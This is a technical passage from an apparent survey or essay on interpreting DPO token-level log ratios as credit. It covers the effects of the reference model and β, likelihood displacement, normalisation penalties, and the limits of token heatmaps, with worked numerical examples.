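So the proposition holds for any two language models that give positive probability to the same texts. The first model could be an untrained network with random weights, and its partial sums would still be exact exponential averages of its own final scores. Yuan and colleagues rightly present this generality as an advantage, because it lets the method work with many training objectives. But it also means that the proposition is no evidence that the scores track correctness, which has to come from the training.

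By Proposition 3.2, the partial sum lies between the average of L over the reference model's continuations and the maximum of L over all continuations. It approaches the average as β becomes large and the maximum as β approaches zero. Both limits are taken with the final scores held fixed, which in practice means training a new model for each β. For two given models, changing β only multiplies every log ratio by the same number.

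The table shows what this does to the four responses. The preferences and the even-handed reference model are the same in every column.

| Token | β near 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 | β very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.167 | 0.288 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| B | −1.099 | −0.761 | −0.405 | −0.304 | −0.275 |
| C after A | 0 | 0.170 | 0.405 | 0.512 | 0.549 |
| D after A | −1.099 | −0.928 | −0.693 | −0.587 | −0.549 |

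With a small β, a token's log ratio is its loss relative to the best possible continuation. A and C get zero, and the wrong choices B and D each get the full penalty. With a large β, each token gets the amount by which it changes the reference model's average result, and C gets twice as much as A. Both are reasonable definitions of credit, and the preferences give no reason to choose one over the other.

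Yuan and colleagues do suggest that a value between two earlier kinds of estimate could be more accurate. Both kinds label a step by sampling many continuations from it. One uses the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, which is too low if the sampling model is weak. The other accepts the step if any continuation succeeds, which is too generous. A value between an underestimate and an overestimate could be more accurate, but it can also be far from the truth, and its position between them depends on β. They chose β = 0.05 for their experiments by trying out values.

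### The same preferences with a different reference model

The reference model can change the token values even more than β can. Suppose it still chooses evenly between A and B, but writes C after A with probability 0.9. The raters' preferences are unchanged and β is 1. The soft value after A rises to log(0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.030, and the value at the prompt rises to log(0.5 × 2.8 + 0.5) = 0.642. For comparison, a third reference model writes C after A with probability 0.1.

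| Token | C after A has probability 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.288 | 0.388 | 0.087 |
| B | −0.405 | −0.642 | −0.095 |
| C after A | 0.405 | 0.069 | 0.916 |
| D after A | −0.693 | −1.030 | −0.182 |

With the first reference model, C has more credit than A. With the second, A has more than five times as much credit as C, and with the third, C has more than ten times as much as A. In all three columns, AC's total is 1.099 higher than each of the other totals, so all three predict the same choices.

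This happens because the log ratio credits a token for improving on what the reference model would have done. If the reference model nearly always writes C after A, then writing C is only a small improvement, and most of the credit goes to A. In the atmosphere example, "dioxide" had a log ratio of zero because the reference model was certain to write it after "carbon". With a less confident reference model, "dioxide" would have shared the credit or blame.

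The log ratio suits the question of where DPO training changed the model's choices, but it is an odd measure of how much a word contributes to the quality of a text, since C loses most of its credit here only because the reference model got better at writing it.

Yuan and colleagues noticed this in their own application. Both models may give a good step in a solution a high probability, which lowers its score, while a bad step that both models give a low probability may score too well. They therefore tried leaving out the reference model. On 500 competition problems, they had their models choose the best of several solutions, judging each by its weakest step. With the reference model in both training and scoring, the chosen solutions were correct 50.4% of the time on average. Without it in training, the figure was about 50%, whether or not they used it for scoring. The underlying Llama model,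 used the same way with no further training, reached 45.8%.

Leaving out the reference model changes the step scores, but it hardly changed how often the best-scoring solution was right. So this kind of test supports the claim that log probabilities carry useful information about steps, but it can't be used to determine which set of step scores is better. Yuan and colleagues justify the omission by noting that a uniform reference model only adds a constant. However, it adds that constant for each token, so the total shifts more for longer texts.

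### Two claims of uniqueness

Several papers prove narrower results than their wording suggests. The wording implies that DPO recovers the true credit of each token, or that its log ratio is the only correct choice.

*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) uses log ratios to pick out important tokens. Yang, Liu and colleagues train a small model with DPO, compute the log ratio of every token in a large dataset, and keep the highest-scoring tokens of each preferred response and the lowest-scoring tokens of each rejected one. The final model trains only on these tokens. With 30% of the tokens, it did better than the competing methods they tested.

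Yang and colleagues write that the log ratio "marks the contribution of each action" and refer to "the optimal token-level reward function". Their theorem assumes that total credit is the sum of some token credits r. They derive an equation relating r to the log ratio and two soft values, then add it up over the response, which cancels every soft value except the prompt's. This shows that the log ratios are a valid split of the total, up to a constant for the prompt, but not that they equal r, because the two differ by exactly the soft values in the equation. In the statement of the theorem, they call the log ratio "another" reward function.

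They also write that the quality of the training data determines how well the log ratio measures each token's contribution. Better data would reduce errors from small or noisy samples, but even perfect data would leave the gap between the log ratio and r. This gap matters for their method, which selects tokens by comparing them with each other. If we could keep only one of the two tokens of AC, we would keep C with the first reference model above and A with the second, although the raters' preferences are identical. The method's good results show that training on tokens with extreme log ratios works, but it could work even if those tokens did not cause the preference.

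Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Differential Information* that, under a condition on the data, only one score computed from the model in training, up to a constant, makes preference fitting recover a given target model. The condition is that the odds of preferring one response to another depend on each response's probability under the target model divided by its probability under the reference model, raised to the power β. The score must then be β log(p/q) plus a constant, where p is the response's probability under the model in training and q is its probability under the reference model. In a test with artificial data that met the condition, DPO came closer to the target than four other objectives.

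The score in this theorem belongs to a complete response. The proof assumes that the comparisons cover all possible responses, an assumption that Won and colleagues examine, and concludes that the fitted scores match the target's up to one constant. The model must then be the target model, so both the total score and the model are unique under that assumption. The proof does not refer to single tokens, and the artificial data had none because each response was one choice from a list. For the four responses, the theorem would fix the totals at 0.693 for AC and −0.405 for each of the others, up to a constant, but it would still hold if the whole 0.693 were assigned to C.

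Rafailov and colleagues are more careful on this point. They write that DPO fits the advantage "for some reward", which is accurate, since all the credit functions that fit the preferences share the same advantage. Zhong and colleagues likewise call the log ratio "a" token-wise reward function. They give it to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm as a reward for each token, along with a score for the complete response. They report a win rate of 22.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 12.9% for the same algorithm with the whole reward on the last token. This result suggests that some splits are much easier to learn from than others, but it does not show that this split is the true one, because any other split of the same totals would have the same best model.

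Zhong and colleagues also have a theoretical argument for this. Suppose that the reward for a response is its log probability under a strong model, and a learner must find the best response by trying responses and seeing their rewards. Suppose also that there are ten possible tokens at each step, responses are five tokens long, and the strong model gives the best response a probability of at least 1/10. Their formulas then give 100,000 trials if the learner sees only totals, while 100 are enough if it also sees the log probability of each token. Log probabilities are never positive, so once the running sum has fallen too low, no continuation can raise it, and the learner can skip every response that begins the same way. If the same totals were placed on the last token, the running sum would stay at zero until the end, and the learner would be back to trying every response.

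## What is left undetermined when only some responses have been compared?

The proof that the preferences, the reference model and β together fix every log ratio uses the totals of all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, but a preference dataset usually has only two for each prompt. The condition that next-token probabilities sum to one then no longer fixes the token values, because a model can move probability to text that nobody has rated.

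### One comparison and two models

The four responses are again AC, AD, BC and BD, with β equal to 1 and a reference model that gives each a probability of 0.25. This time raters have compared only AC and BD, many times, and chose AC at odds of 3 to 1. The DPO loss is lowest when AC's total log ratio is log 3 ≈ 1.099 higher than BD's.

One model reaches this by changing only the first token. It writes A with probability 0.75 and B with 0.25, then chooses evenly between C and D. Another changes only the second token. It chooses evenly between A and B, then after either one writes C with probability 0.75 and D with 0.25.

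| | Only the first token changed | Only the second token changed |
|---|---|---|
| Log ratio of A | 0.405 | 0 |
| Log ratio of C after A | 0 | 0.405 |
| Log ratio of B | −0.693 | 0 |
| Log ratio of D after B | 0 | −0.693 |
| Probability of AC | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Probability of BD | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Probability of AD | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Probability of BC | 0.125 | 0.375 |

Both are language models whose probabilities add up to one at every step. AC has the same total under both models, and so does BD, so both have a DPO loss of 0.562, the lowest possible for ratings at these odds. But a heatmap of AC colours only A for one model and only C for the other, and a heatmap of the rejected response BD likewise colours only B or only D. The ambiguity from shaping doesn't explain this difference, since both columns are already log ratios. The models give different totals to AD and BC, which no rater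 saw.

Comparing AC with AD would distinguish the two models, because the one that changes the first token predicts an even split and the one that changes the second predicts that AC wins 75% of the time. The comparison would determine the log ratio of C after A, since C and D are the only continuations of A, but it would not determine the log ratio of A. Suppose raters are indifferent between AC and AD. The probabilities of AC, AD and BD are then in the ratio 3 : 3 : 1, and the probability of BC is still unknown. If raters would choose AC over BC at 3 to 1, A has probability 0.75 and a log ratio of 0.405. If they would choose BC over AC at 3 to 1, A has probability 0.375 and a log ratio of −0.288. So the credit of A, the first token in the preferred response, can change sign with the quality of BC, which doesn't contain A.

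The comparisons must link all the responses to a prompt into one connected network to determine their relative scores. This takes at least one fewer comparison than there are responses, so four responses need at least three comparisons.

### What normalisation says about the observed text

At any prefix that occurs in the compared responses, the log ratios of the observed next tokens satisfy

sum over observed next tokens a of q(a | s) · exp( ℓ(s, a) / β ) ≤ 1

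This is the earlier condition without the unseen tokens. For a single observed token, it gives an upper limit of β log(1 / q), where q is the probability the reference model gave that token. When β is 1, the log ratio can be at most 0.01 for a token with q = 0.99 and at most 4.6 for a token with q = 0.01. The log ratio has no lower limit in either case.

Conversely, any numbers that keep this sum below one at every observed prefix are the log ratios of some model. Such a model gives each observed token the probability q · exp(ℓ / β), spreads the rest over the unseen tokens in any way, and copies the reference model at every other prefix. Numbers that are all zero or negative always meet this condition, because the observed tokens then take up no more probability than they had under q. So if no number is positive, the shared opening has the same numbers in both responses, and the totals differ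 by the right amount, some model has exactly these log ratios and fits the comparison perfectly. These requirements allow almost any pattern of blame across the two responses.

In the atmosphere example, the response ending in carbon dioxide lost to the one ending in argon at odds of 4 to 1, or log odds of −1.39. When those were the only two possible responses, the log ratio of "dioxide" had to be zero. Real models can write other things, so the whole −1.39 could fall on "dioxide" if the model often writes "monoxide" there instead, or on the end marker if the model keeps writing after the false sentence.

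Several papers prove versions of this for whole responses. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that the DPO loss has exactly one optimum when the sampling covers every response on a finite list. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) proves the same result and adds that if some responses are never sampled, there are other solutions, including some that give the sampled responses arbitrarily small probabilities. *C2-DPO* (2025) points out that a perfect fit to one pair gives only one equation for two unknown probabilities, so both can rise or both can fall, even to zero. In the four-response example, the fit requires only that AC be three times as probable as BD. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 fits as well as the two in the table, but it puts the other 96% on responses that no rater has seen and gives the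 preferred response a total of −2.12.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) calls the DPO objective "heavily under-constrained" and gives an even smaller example with three responses. The data contain one vote for the first response over the second and one vote for the second over the first. Any probabilities that give the first two responses equal probability minimise the loss, including 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and, at least as a limit, 0, 0 and 1.

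*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) argues that even if the learned total credit is accurate wherever there are data, a DPO model isn't guaranteed to perform well, because it may write responses from outside the data. The older two-stage method is safer in this respect because the model generates its own responses during training and is penalized for straying from the reference model. Relatedly, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that if none of the best responses appear in the comparisons, the data may not determine how good those responses are.

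### What decides instead

Training reaches one of the solutions that fit the data, and which one depends on the starting point, the architecture and how the optimiser updates the parameters.

The effect is easy to calculate for the single comparison of AC with BD. Suppose the model is a lookup table, with separate logits after every prefix, and training starts from the reference model and adjusts the logits by gradient descent in very small steps. The gap between the logits of A and B at first grows twice as fast as the gap between C and D after either opening. This is because A and B follow the same prefix, so raising A's logit relative to B's makes AC more likely and BD less likely, whereas the logits after A affect only AC. When the loss reaches its minimum, the log ratio is 0.299 for A and 0.152 for C after A.

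If the second token instead uses the same logits whatever the first token was, an adjustment in favour of C also lowers the probability of D in the rejected response, so it has as much effect as one in favour of A. Training then ends with 0.237 on each of A and C. The data, the loss and the starting point are the same as before, and only the model's dependence on the first token has changed.

| Token | Separate logits after A and B | Shared logits for the second token |
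|---|---|---|
| A | 0.299 | 0.237 |
| C after A | 0.152 | 0.237 |
| B | −0.428 | −0.312 |
| D after B | −0.219 | −0.312 |

A large language model shares nearly all its parameters across prefixes and prompts, so its solution also depends on the other pairs in the dataset. This may well help. If raters rejected false statements in thousands of other responses, those comparisons are some evidence that "carbon" deserves the blame. But the optimiser also affects which tokens get the blame. When a token's logit changes slightly, its log probability changes by (1 − p) times as much, where p is the token's probability. The gradient on the logit is therefore fifty times as large for a token with probability 0.5 as for one with probability 0.99, so "dioxide" would get little of the blame at first, only because the reference model gave it a high probability.

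Estimating odds of 3 to 1 requires many ratings of the same pair, but preference datasets often have one label per pair. With one label, the loss for that pair keeps falling as the gap between the totals grows, so it has no minimum, and the size of the log ratios depends on when training stops. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues observe in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) that the total credits implied by DPO tend to overfit and drift towards infinite size, which frequently produces degenerate models.

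### Both responses become less likely

This matters in practice because training substantially changes the probability of unseen text. During DPO, the probability of the rejected responses falls, and that of the preferred responses usually falls too. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

Some of the fall in the likelihood of the preferred responses is harmless, because their average log ratio must fall when developers have fine-tuned the reference model on them. But Rafailov and colleagues warn that DPO then lowers the likelihood of all the data in favour of "extrapolated responses". The training, rather than the comparisons, determines how far the likelihood of the observed responses falls and which responses replace them.

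*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tests this directly with a small recurrent network that writes sequences by choosing one of three actions at each step, as if writing text with a three-word vocabulary. The data consist of a single preference between two sequences. The network first had the usual fine-tuning on the preferred sequence. Training with DPO and with two related methods then lowered the probability of the two compared sequences, and some sequences that appeared nowhere in the data received a substantial share of the probability.

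In language models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, the same paper found that the win rate first improved and then got worse as the log ratio of the preferred responses fell. Some fall therefore seems to be part of how DPO improves a model. The paper also found little or no correlation between how accurately a DPO model ranked pairs of responses and how well it wrote. One would expect this if many quite different models fit the comparisons about equally well, although other things could explain it.

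It is hard to observe where the lost probability goes, because it can be spread very thin. Malladi (2024) points out in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* that a model may put a tiny probability on each of a vast number of strings that never end, and that this can add up to a great deal. No sample would show one of these strings in full. These strings also matter for the theory, since the normalising constant in DPO's derivation may not exist unless something limits the length of responses.

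The fall in probability is easier to see in the observed text, where it varies greatly between tokens. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* reports that the changes to the few most affected tokens become extreme when β is lower. The average difference in log probability can reach −10, which means that the trained model writes a token about 22,000 times less often than the reference model did. The penalty on the response as a whole doesn't prevent this.

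### Holding the observed probability in place

The most detailed study of the problem is *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026). It starts from the fact that the normalising constant Z(x) cancels out of the DPO loss, so the loss does not push the model to match it. An abstract of the same work, titled *Normalized Rewards for Preference Learning*, attributes over-optimisation partly to a mismatch between the constant implied by the trained model and the one implied by the best model.

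In their example, the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The training data contain one comparison, in which the second response beats the first. If both of these become less likely, the third becomes more likely, although no comparison includes it.

The talk of a mismatched constant needs some care. A softmax keeps a model's probabilities normalised throughout training, so the constant for its own log ratios is always exactly one. What can change is how much of the total the observed pair takes up, and this is what Im and colleagues control. To the DPO loss they add the penalty

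λ · [ log( (p̄(y) + p̄(y′)) / (q̄(y) + q̄(y′)) ) ]²

where y and y′ are the two responses and λ sets the strength. The bar means that they take the probability of a response to the power of one over its length, because otherwise long responses would have vanishingly small probabilities. The penalty is zero when the pair has the same combined weight under the trained model as under the reference model.

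They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-7B-SFT on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with and without the change. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the average change from the model before training on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, with penalty | Knowledge tests, DPO | Knowledge tests, with penalty |
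|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 23.7 | 25.5 | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama | 21.7 | 25.0 | −3.3 | +3.0 |
| OLMo | 9.0 | 9.9 | −1.6 | +0.7 |

The gain for Llama is 15%, not the "more than 20%" in the abstract. The penalty does not account for all of it, since the new version also compares length-normalised probabilities. When Im and colleagues kept the length normalisation and set λ to zero, the win rate was 0.7 to 1.9 points lower, depending on the model. Still, the knowledge test results improve in all three cases, so some of the damage done by DPO seems to have come from changes that the comparisons did not require.

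In the Llama model trained with plain DPO, most tokens had a log ratio (without the factor β) between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest value in a response was typically around −10. A few outlier tokens therefore account for much of the fall in likelihood, which may be why these models still write well. With the penalty, the outliers in Llama shrank while the overall distribution hardly changed. In Mistral, the average outlier became more extreme, going from −4.1 with plain DPO to −6.0 with the penalty, so the penalty does not reliably remove outliers.

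The penalty can determine how much credit a whole response gets, but not how that credit is divided among its tokens, as the four-response example shows. Without the length adjustment, the penalty would require AC and BD to keep their combined probability of 0.5. Together with the odds of 3 to 1, this fixes their probabilities at exactly 0.375 and 0.125. But both models in the first table have these probabilities, so the penalty doesn't distinguish between them. The length adjustment doesn't help, because the penalty still depends only on the probabilities of whole responses.

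### Steering the fall

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, study the training dynamics instead. They want the preferred response to stay as likely or become more likely while the rejected one becomes less likely. The gap in likelihood can also grow when both responses become more likely and the preferred one rises faster, or when both become less likely and the rejected one falls faster.

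Let g be the gradient of the preferred response's log probability, meaning the direction in which a change of the model's parameters raises it fastest, and h the same for the rejected response. A training method gives weight a to raising the preferred response and weight b to lowering the rejected one. For very small steps, the rates of change are

preferred: a |g|² − b (g · h)

rejected: a (g · h) − b |h|²

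The responses answer the same prompt and share much of their content, so g and h usually point in similar directions and g · h is positive. Lowering the probability of the rejected response then also lowers that of the preferred one. In DPO, a and b are equal. Suppose both are 1, g has length 1, h has length 2 and g · h is 1.2. The log-probability of the preferred response then changes at a rate of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and that of the rejected response at 1.2 − 4 = −2.8. The gap between them grows, so the loss falls even though the preferred response becomes less likely.

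With a twice as large as b, the rates would be 0.8 and −1.6. In this example any ratio of a to b between 1.2 and 3.33 gives the desired result, and Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. Their method, reward calibration, rescales the gradients during training so that the ratio falls inside the band more often, without changing the loss. They report that it reduces displacement for various objectives and often improves benchmark results. They present the equations as a way to find the sign of each change, not to forecast the exact course of training. That seems right, since g and h change at every step.

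The equations, like the penalty of Im and colleagues, apply to whole responses. Both models in the first table raise AC from 0.25 to 0.375 and lower BD from 0.25 to 0.125, so both meet the goal of reward calibration. Fixing displacement makes DPO models behave better, but rebalancing the gradients differently also changes the token values, without adding any information about the raters.

### Do real training runs disagree about single tokens?

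Models with the same preference accuracy can in principle have very different token values, but this does not show that models trained in the normal way do. One could test this by training several DPO models from the same reference model with the same β, varying only the random seed or the sample of preference pairs. If the models predict held-out preferences equally well, their log ratios can then be compared token by token on the same texts. There seems to be no published study of this kind.

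Researchers usually repeat training runs to check whether the average improvement is stable. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a paper on training models to put the internal representations of language models into words, reports DPO runs with five random seeds. The score for capturing the gist rose by 0.089 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.010 between seeds, and the score for detail rose by 0.070, with a standard deviation of 0.009. The improvement was therefore stable. However, two models could score equally well on both measures and still place the credit on different words, which such averages would not reveal.

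The closest thing to a comparison of tokens is in the appendix of Im and colleagues' paper. Their two versions of OLMo ranked UltraFeedback pairs with similar accuracy, 71.1% for plain DPO and 73.3% with the penalty. In a sample of 55,261 tokens, plain DPO pushed 1,016 below a log ratio of −2, again without β. The penalised model had 2,764 tokens below −2.44, a stricter threshold. Both sets of outliers contain many line breaks, end markers and full stops, but line breaks made up 20% of the outliers under plain DPO, counting other white space, and 9% with the penalty. Words such as "help" and "know" were outliers only in the penalised model.

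This looks like the kind of disagreement that the two-model example predicts, but the evidence is weak. The two runs differ in loss function, β and learning rate, and changing β alone is enough to change the log ratios, even with perfect data. Zhao and colleagues report that, within a single run, the tokens with the largest log ratios at an early checkpoint are often not those with the largest at the end, but an unfinished model need not agree with a finished one.

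If someone does run the experiment, varying only the seed will probably be too weak a test. Every DPO run starts from the reference model, so a new seed changes little more than the order of the training pairs. Five runs with different seeds could give similar token values because they share a starting point, an architecture and a dataset, and those values would still depend partly on all three. Using different samples of preference pairs, or training different architectures on the same pairs, would be more informative, although a new architecture normally comes with a new reference model, which also changes the log ratios.

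## What can and cannot be read from a token heatmap?

The best-known token heatmap comes from *From r to Q*, in which Rafailov and colleagues asked whether a model trained with DPO gives credit to the right words. They trained Pythia 2.8B to summarise Reddit posts, as in their search experiments. In the post they chose, someone names a salary range of $38,000 to $45,000 in a job interview, gets an offer of $38,000 and wonders whether to negotiate. An accurate summary gives the offer as 38k and describes the job as entry level. They made a copy with two errors, changing the offer to 250k and the job to a management position, and coloured every token of both summaries by its log ratio.

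They report that the colours mark both errors and hardly change elsewhere, and conclude that the model can assign credit. They were particularly encouraged that the second error stood out in a text that already contained the first. Their appendix has two more such pairs. The errors are "busted knee" in a summary of a runner's post about shin splints and "iPhone" in a summary of a post about video cameras. In all three pairs, the accurate summary also had the higher total.

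Three pairs are only an illustration, and Rafailov and colleagues call their observations qualitative and ask for a larger study. That study would need surprising but accurate edits as well as wrong ones, to test whether the colours respond to errors or to unexpected words. The scale is also easy to read backwards. According to the caption, a darker token has a higher log ratio, so a penalised word should look paler than the words around it.

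### What a colour stands for

For a prefix s, define the outlook for the whole response as

U(s) = β log( average of exp(R(x, y) / β) )

where the average is over the ways in which the reference model could complete s. A finished response has nothing left to complete, so its outlook is its total credit. At any other point, U is the credit of the tokens so far plus the soft value, so the equation that relates the log ratio to the soft value becomes

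ℓ(sₜ, yₜ) = U(sₜ₊₁) − U(sₜ)

A token's colour therefore shows how the outlook changes at that token. The outlook before the token already averages over everything the reference model might have written there instead. If "250" has a strongly negative log ratio, the summaries the reference model would complete from "was offered 250" are worse, by the exponential average, than those it would complete from "was offered".

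Yuan and colleagues proved that the equation still holds exactly for an imperfectly trained model if R is replaced by the model's own score for the response. The heatmap therefore always shows the outlook according to the model, but it shows the outlook according to the raters only to the extent that the model's scores match their choices.

A few strongly coloured words don't show that the colours match each token's credit. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies the same kind of measurement to a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, under two prompts, one that gives the user's time profile as "morning" and one that leaves it empty. The paper reports that the differences in log probability concentrate on the tokens tied to that information, although no preference training took place between the two measurements. One would expect strong colours on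 a few words from any two models that differ on one particular point, whatever caused the difference.

### Blame falls where the outcome becomes predictable

In the atmosphere example, let β be 1 again, and suppose every response that ends up naming argon has a total credit of log 4 and every other response has zero. If the reference model names argon with probability P when it completes s, the outlook is U(s) = log(1 + 3P). In the original version, P is 0.5 before "carbon" and 0 after it, so "carbon" gets log 1 − log 2.5 = −0.92.

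Small changes in the wording or the reference model can move the blame to other tokens. Suppose the response reads "The third most is of course carbon dioxide", and the reference model names argon only 2% of the time after "of course", because writers tend to use the phrase for the answer everybody expects. Nearly all the blame then falls on "of course", counted here as one token, although the phrase is not false. Or suppose the sentence has its original wording, but the reference model corrects itself three times out of four after naming carbon dioxide, and raters like a corrected answer as much as one that was right from the start. Naming carbon dioxide then lowers the expected rating only a little, and most of the blame falls on the end marker, because stopping there rules out the correction.

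| Token | Original example | "of course" added | Reference model often corrects itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| "of course" | not in the text | −0.86 | not in the text |
| "carbon" | −0.92 | −0.06 | −0.11 |
| end marker | 0 | 0 | −1.18 |
| Total | −0.92 | −0.92 | −1.29 |

The raters have the same opinions in all three columns. Only the reference model's habits, and in one case a harmless phrase, are different.

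Experiments on mathematical reasoning have found a similar gap between where an error occurs and where failure becomes certain. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) had a model continue 64 times from each token of incorrect solutions, and called a token critical if no continuation after it reached the right answer. The critical token was often not the one that human annotators marked as the error. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) looked for tokens at which the success rate drops sharply. Deleting the first such token and continuing from there rescued more solutions than deleting the critical token in 18 of 19 comparable combinations of model and dataset.

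These papers measure success rates rather than log ratios, but the outlook formula connects the two. Suppose a correct solution has a total credit of 1 and an incorrect one has 0. Along an incorrect solution, the reference model's success rate falls from 0.6 to 0.1 at the cliff token and from 0.1 to 0 at the critical token, which comes later. With a very large β, the log ratios of these tokens are −0.5 and −0.1. With β at 0.05, the value that Yuan and colleagues chose, they are −0.09 and −0.88. So the heatmap mostly highlights the cliff token when β is large and the critical token when β is small, even if both models fit the same preferences perfectly.

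### Zero is not a neutral colour

Many heatmaps make it easy to read positive tokens as good and negative ones as bad, but the sign of the average log ratio depends on which model wrote the text. Let p be the trained model and q the reference model. When q picks the next token, the average log ratio is −β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(q‖p), which is zero or less. When p picks it, the average is β times KL(p‖q), which is zero or more. Unless the two models agree completely, text sampled from the reference model therefore has a negative log ratio on average, and text sampled from the trained model has a positive one, though the two averages can differ in size. In the example with four responses, the first token averages −0.059 under the reference model and +0.057 under the trained one, and the whole response averages −0.13 and +0.14.

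An answer written by the trained model will tend to look good on the heatmap, because the model tends to pick tokens that training made more likely. An answer from the reference model will tend to look bad, even if raters would like it, because it tends to contain tokens that training made less likely. Small averages per token can still add up, so a 300-token answer with an average of −0.02 has a total of −6. For text from a person or a third model, as in the edited summaries, the average could be positive or negative.

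A value near zero means only that the token hardly changed the expected outcome. The most common reason is probably that the reference model was already nearly certain of the token. The log ratio then can't be much above zero, and it will be far below zero only if training made the token much less likely. A false word therefore gets little or no colour if both models give it a probability near one.

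### The end marker

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* found that DPO changes the probabilities of a few vocabulary entries far more than the rest. In its experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, most changes were downward. Among the entries that occurred at least 100 times, the end marker's probability fell the most, and it fell further as β got smaller. The outputs also became longer, and at the β that worked best, their average length was about 75% higher than before training.

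The researchers take this as a sign that the model learned to prefer long outputs. If so, the log-ratio convention requires large negative values on the end marker. Being too short is a property of the whole response, but it becomes final at the end marker. A heavily penalised end marker therefore doesn't mean that the closing sentence is bad. A heatmap that omits the end marker may omit the value with the largest magnitude in the response.

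The same experiments show that the usual check on a DPO model, how often its total log ratio ranks held-out pairs correctly, reveals little about its token values. As β went from 0.1 down to 0.005, the changes in single tokens became much more extreme, but the share of pairs ranked correctly only moved between 71.8% and 76.6%. For a second model, Tulu 2, training at the smallest β made the output degenerate, yet the log ratios still ranked 75.0% of the pairs correctly. Ranking accuracy would therefore not reveal that a heatmap came from such a model.

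These changes in log probability do not include the factor β. With β at 0.01, a change of −10 is a credit of −0.1. Omitting β leaves the pattern within one heatmap unchanged but affects comparisons between heatmaps from models trained with different values of β.

### Colours on different prompts

The log ratios of a response's tokens add up to R(x, y) − U(x), the response's total credit minus the outlook at the prompt. That outlook depends on how well the reference model already answers the prompt.

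Suppose that on two questions, a right answer has a total credit of log 4 and a wrong answer has zero. The reference model answers the easy question correctly 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time. The log ratios then add up to 0.08 for a right answer to the easy question and 1.12 for a right answer to the hard one. For wrong answers, the totals are −1.31 and −0.26. The right answer to the easy question is almost colourless, and the wrong answer to it looks five times as bad as the wrong answer to the hard one, although the credits are the same for both questions.

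The data contain no comparisons across prompts, so they don't support even the assumption that the credits are the same. A search for the "worst" tokens across many prompts will mostly find places where the reference model was good and the text departed from what that model would have written.

### An objection from mathematics problems

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025; not the team that proposed reward calibration) reject the DPO log ratio as a reward for single tokens in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*. They argue that a token can be probable without being good, especially if the model is imperfectly trained and, for example, confident but wrong, and that the reference model adds uncertainty and can cause outliers. Their main example is a heatmap of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. The DPO model gives high values to the line breaks in both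 solutions and overlooks important numbers ("$7" and "$133" in the correct solution, "$135" in the incorrect one).

The argument about probable tokens applies more to log probabilities than to log ratios, because a token that both models consider near certain has a log ratio of about zero. The argument about the reference model is right. The same dependence on the reference model made C worth more than A with one reference model and less with another.

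Overlooking the numbers may not be a failure. They appear to come from a 5% discount on $140, where the correct solution subtracts $7 and the incorrect one subtracts $5. After "5% of 140 equals", the next number is nearly certain. Chen and colleagues trained their DPO model with β at 0.2, so if the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.99, its log ratio multiplied by β can be at most 0.002, however important the token is. Likewise, 135 is the correct result of subtracting 5 from 140. If the incorrect solution reached 135 that way, the blame belongs to the earlier token that committed it to subtracting 5.

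The high values on line breaks are harder to justify. A line break could deserve credit if it commits the solution to another careful step, but the same high values in a correct and an incorrect solution look more like noise. The display may cause part of the effect. Its values have been rescaled to average zero, so a line break with a negative log ratio can appear as a reward if the other tokens' log ratios are lower still. Zhao and colleagues attribute such noisy values to an early stage of training, not to the log ratio itself. However, line breaks were also prominent among the outliers in the finished OLMo models of Im and colleagues.

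Zhao and colleagues also measured the noise in each token's log ratio, meaning how much it varied between checkpoints in the second half of training. This noise had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the reference model's uncertainty about the next token, where 1 would mean that the two orderings agree completely. So the colours are least reliable where the reference model could have continued in many ways, which presumably includes the start of a new line or sentence. They found almost no correlation between the noise on neighbouring tokens, which is a good reason to add up the log ratios over a phrase such as "management position" and read the sum as one value. By the outlook formula, the sum is the change in the outlook from the beginning of the phrase to its end, however the model divided that change among the words.

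Chen and colleagues propose a separate network that scores each token, which they call Q-RM. In their heatmap it gives a high value to "0.05" in the correct solution and a low one to "$135" in the incorrect one. They compared it with DPO log ratios as a reward for training a small Llama model:

| Measure | DPO log ratios | Q-RM |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems solved at the first attempt | 68.7% | 72.2% |
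| Competition mathematics problems solved at the first attempt | 27.4% | 33.0% |
| Response pairs ranked correctly, safety | 77.8% | 71.4% |
| Response pairs ranked correctly, reasoning | 84.7% | 82.2% |

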